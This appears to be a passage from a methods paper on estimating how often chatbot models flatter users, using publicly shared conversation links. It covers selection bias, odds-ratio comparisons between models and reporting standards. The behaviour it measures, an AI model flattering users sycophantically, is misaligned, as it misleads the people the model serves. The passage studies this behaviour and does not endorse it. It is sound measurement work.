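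A short questionnaire could fill some of these gaps. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) interviewed users about when and why they had shared conversations, with whom, and who they thought could open the links. Donors could answer the same questions and say whether they had posted each link publicly.

The file also includes the ID of each link, which should let researchers check whether the Internet Archive saved the page, if donors agree. They could then estimate a selection ratio for the whole route from private account to archived page. The archive might hold few of the links, so this estimate would need many more donors.

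The donors may also share differently from other users, so the range for r should be wider than the confidence interval. If the interval were 1.5 to 2.6, a researcher might use 1 to 4. With an observed rate of 30%, the true rate would then be between 9.7% and 30%. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, propose benchmarks for judging how much an unmeasured trait could bias a survey. The earlier example, where people shared advice five times as often as other subjects, can serve as a similar benchmark. Topic alone produced a ratio of 2.4 there, so a researcher who assumes that r could be 10 should explain what would influence sharing so much more strongly than topic did.

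### When comparisons between models survive

Researchers may be able to compare two models even if they can't estimate either model's true rate. Observed odds equal r times true odds, so if r is the same for both models, it cancels out, and the ratio of their observed odds equals the ratio of their true odds.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
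| True rate | 9% | 3% | 6 points | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Observed rate at r = 5 | 33% | 13% | 20 points | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Selection more than triples the difference in percentage points and reduces the ratio of rates, but the odds ratio is still 3.2. Studies that compare models in a public collection should therefore report the odds ratio. Labelling errors can still distort it. If a grader flags 80% of sycophantic conversations and 5% of the others for both models, the observed odds ratio falls to about 2.4.

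Publicity about one model can reverse the comparison. Suppose news stories about Model B's flattery lead people to look for examples and post them, which raises its selection ratio from 5 to 20. Its observed rate rises from 13% to 38%, higher than Model A's 33%, although Model B is still sycophantic only 3% of the time. The observed odds ratio is now 0.8, because

observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (r for Model A / r for Model B)

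Comparisons that involve GPT-4o in April and May 2025 are especially at risk from unequal selection ratios. So are comparisons between platforms in ShareChat, because those platforms have different sharing features. Equal ratios are more plausible when models are compared on the same platform in the same months, unless one of the models was in the news.

Researchers can also assume a range for the ratio between the two r values. If the observed odds ratio is 3.2 and neither model's r is more than twice the other's, the true odds ratio is between 1.6 and 6.4, so Model A is more sycophantic throughout the range. This conclusion would fail only if Model A's r were at least 3.2 times Model B's.

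Two models that behave differently can also produce identical results. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives an example with scores between 0 and 1. The first model's scores are spread evenly, and the collection keeps all of them. The second model produces more high scores, but the collection is less likely to keep them. The two sets of collected scores look the same. Before selection, however, 10% of the first model's scores are above 0.9, compared with 18.1% of the second's.

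### What to report

A study that estimates sycophancy from a selected collection should give at least the following details. The figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | All ChatGPT conversations on personal accounts in June 2025 |
| Unit | Conversations with at least one sycophantic reply |
| Route of collection | Public links that users created and the Internet Archive saved |
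| Observed rate | 30% of 1,000 conversations, with human checks of the labels |
| Assumed range of r | 1/3 to 3, because users may share striking flattery but withhold private advice |
| Resulting interval | 12.5–56%, before labelling and random error |

Researchers should also say how large r would have to be to overturn their main conclusion, so that readers who prefer a different range for r can judge it. In this example, the claim that at least 10% of conversations were sycophantic holds unless r is greater than 3.9.
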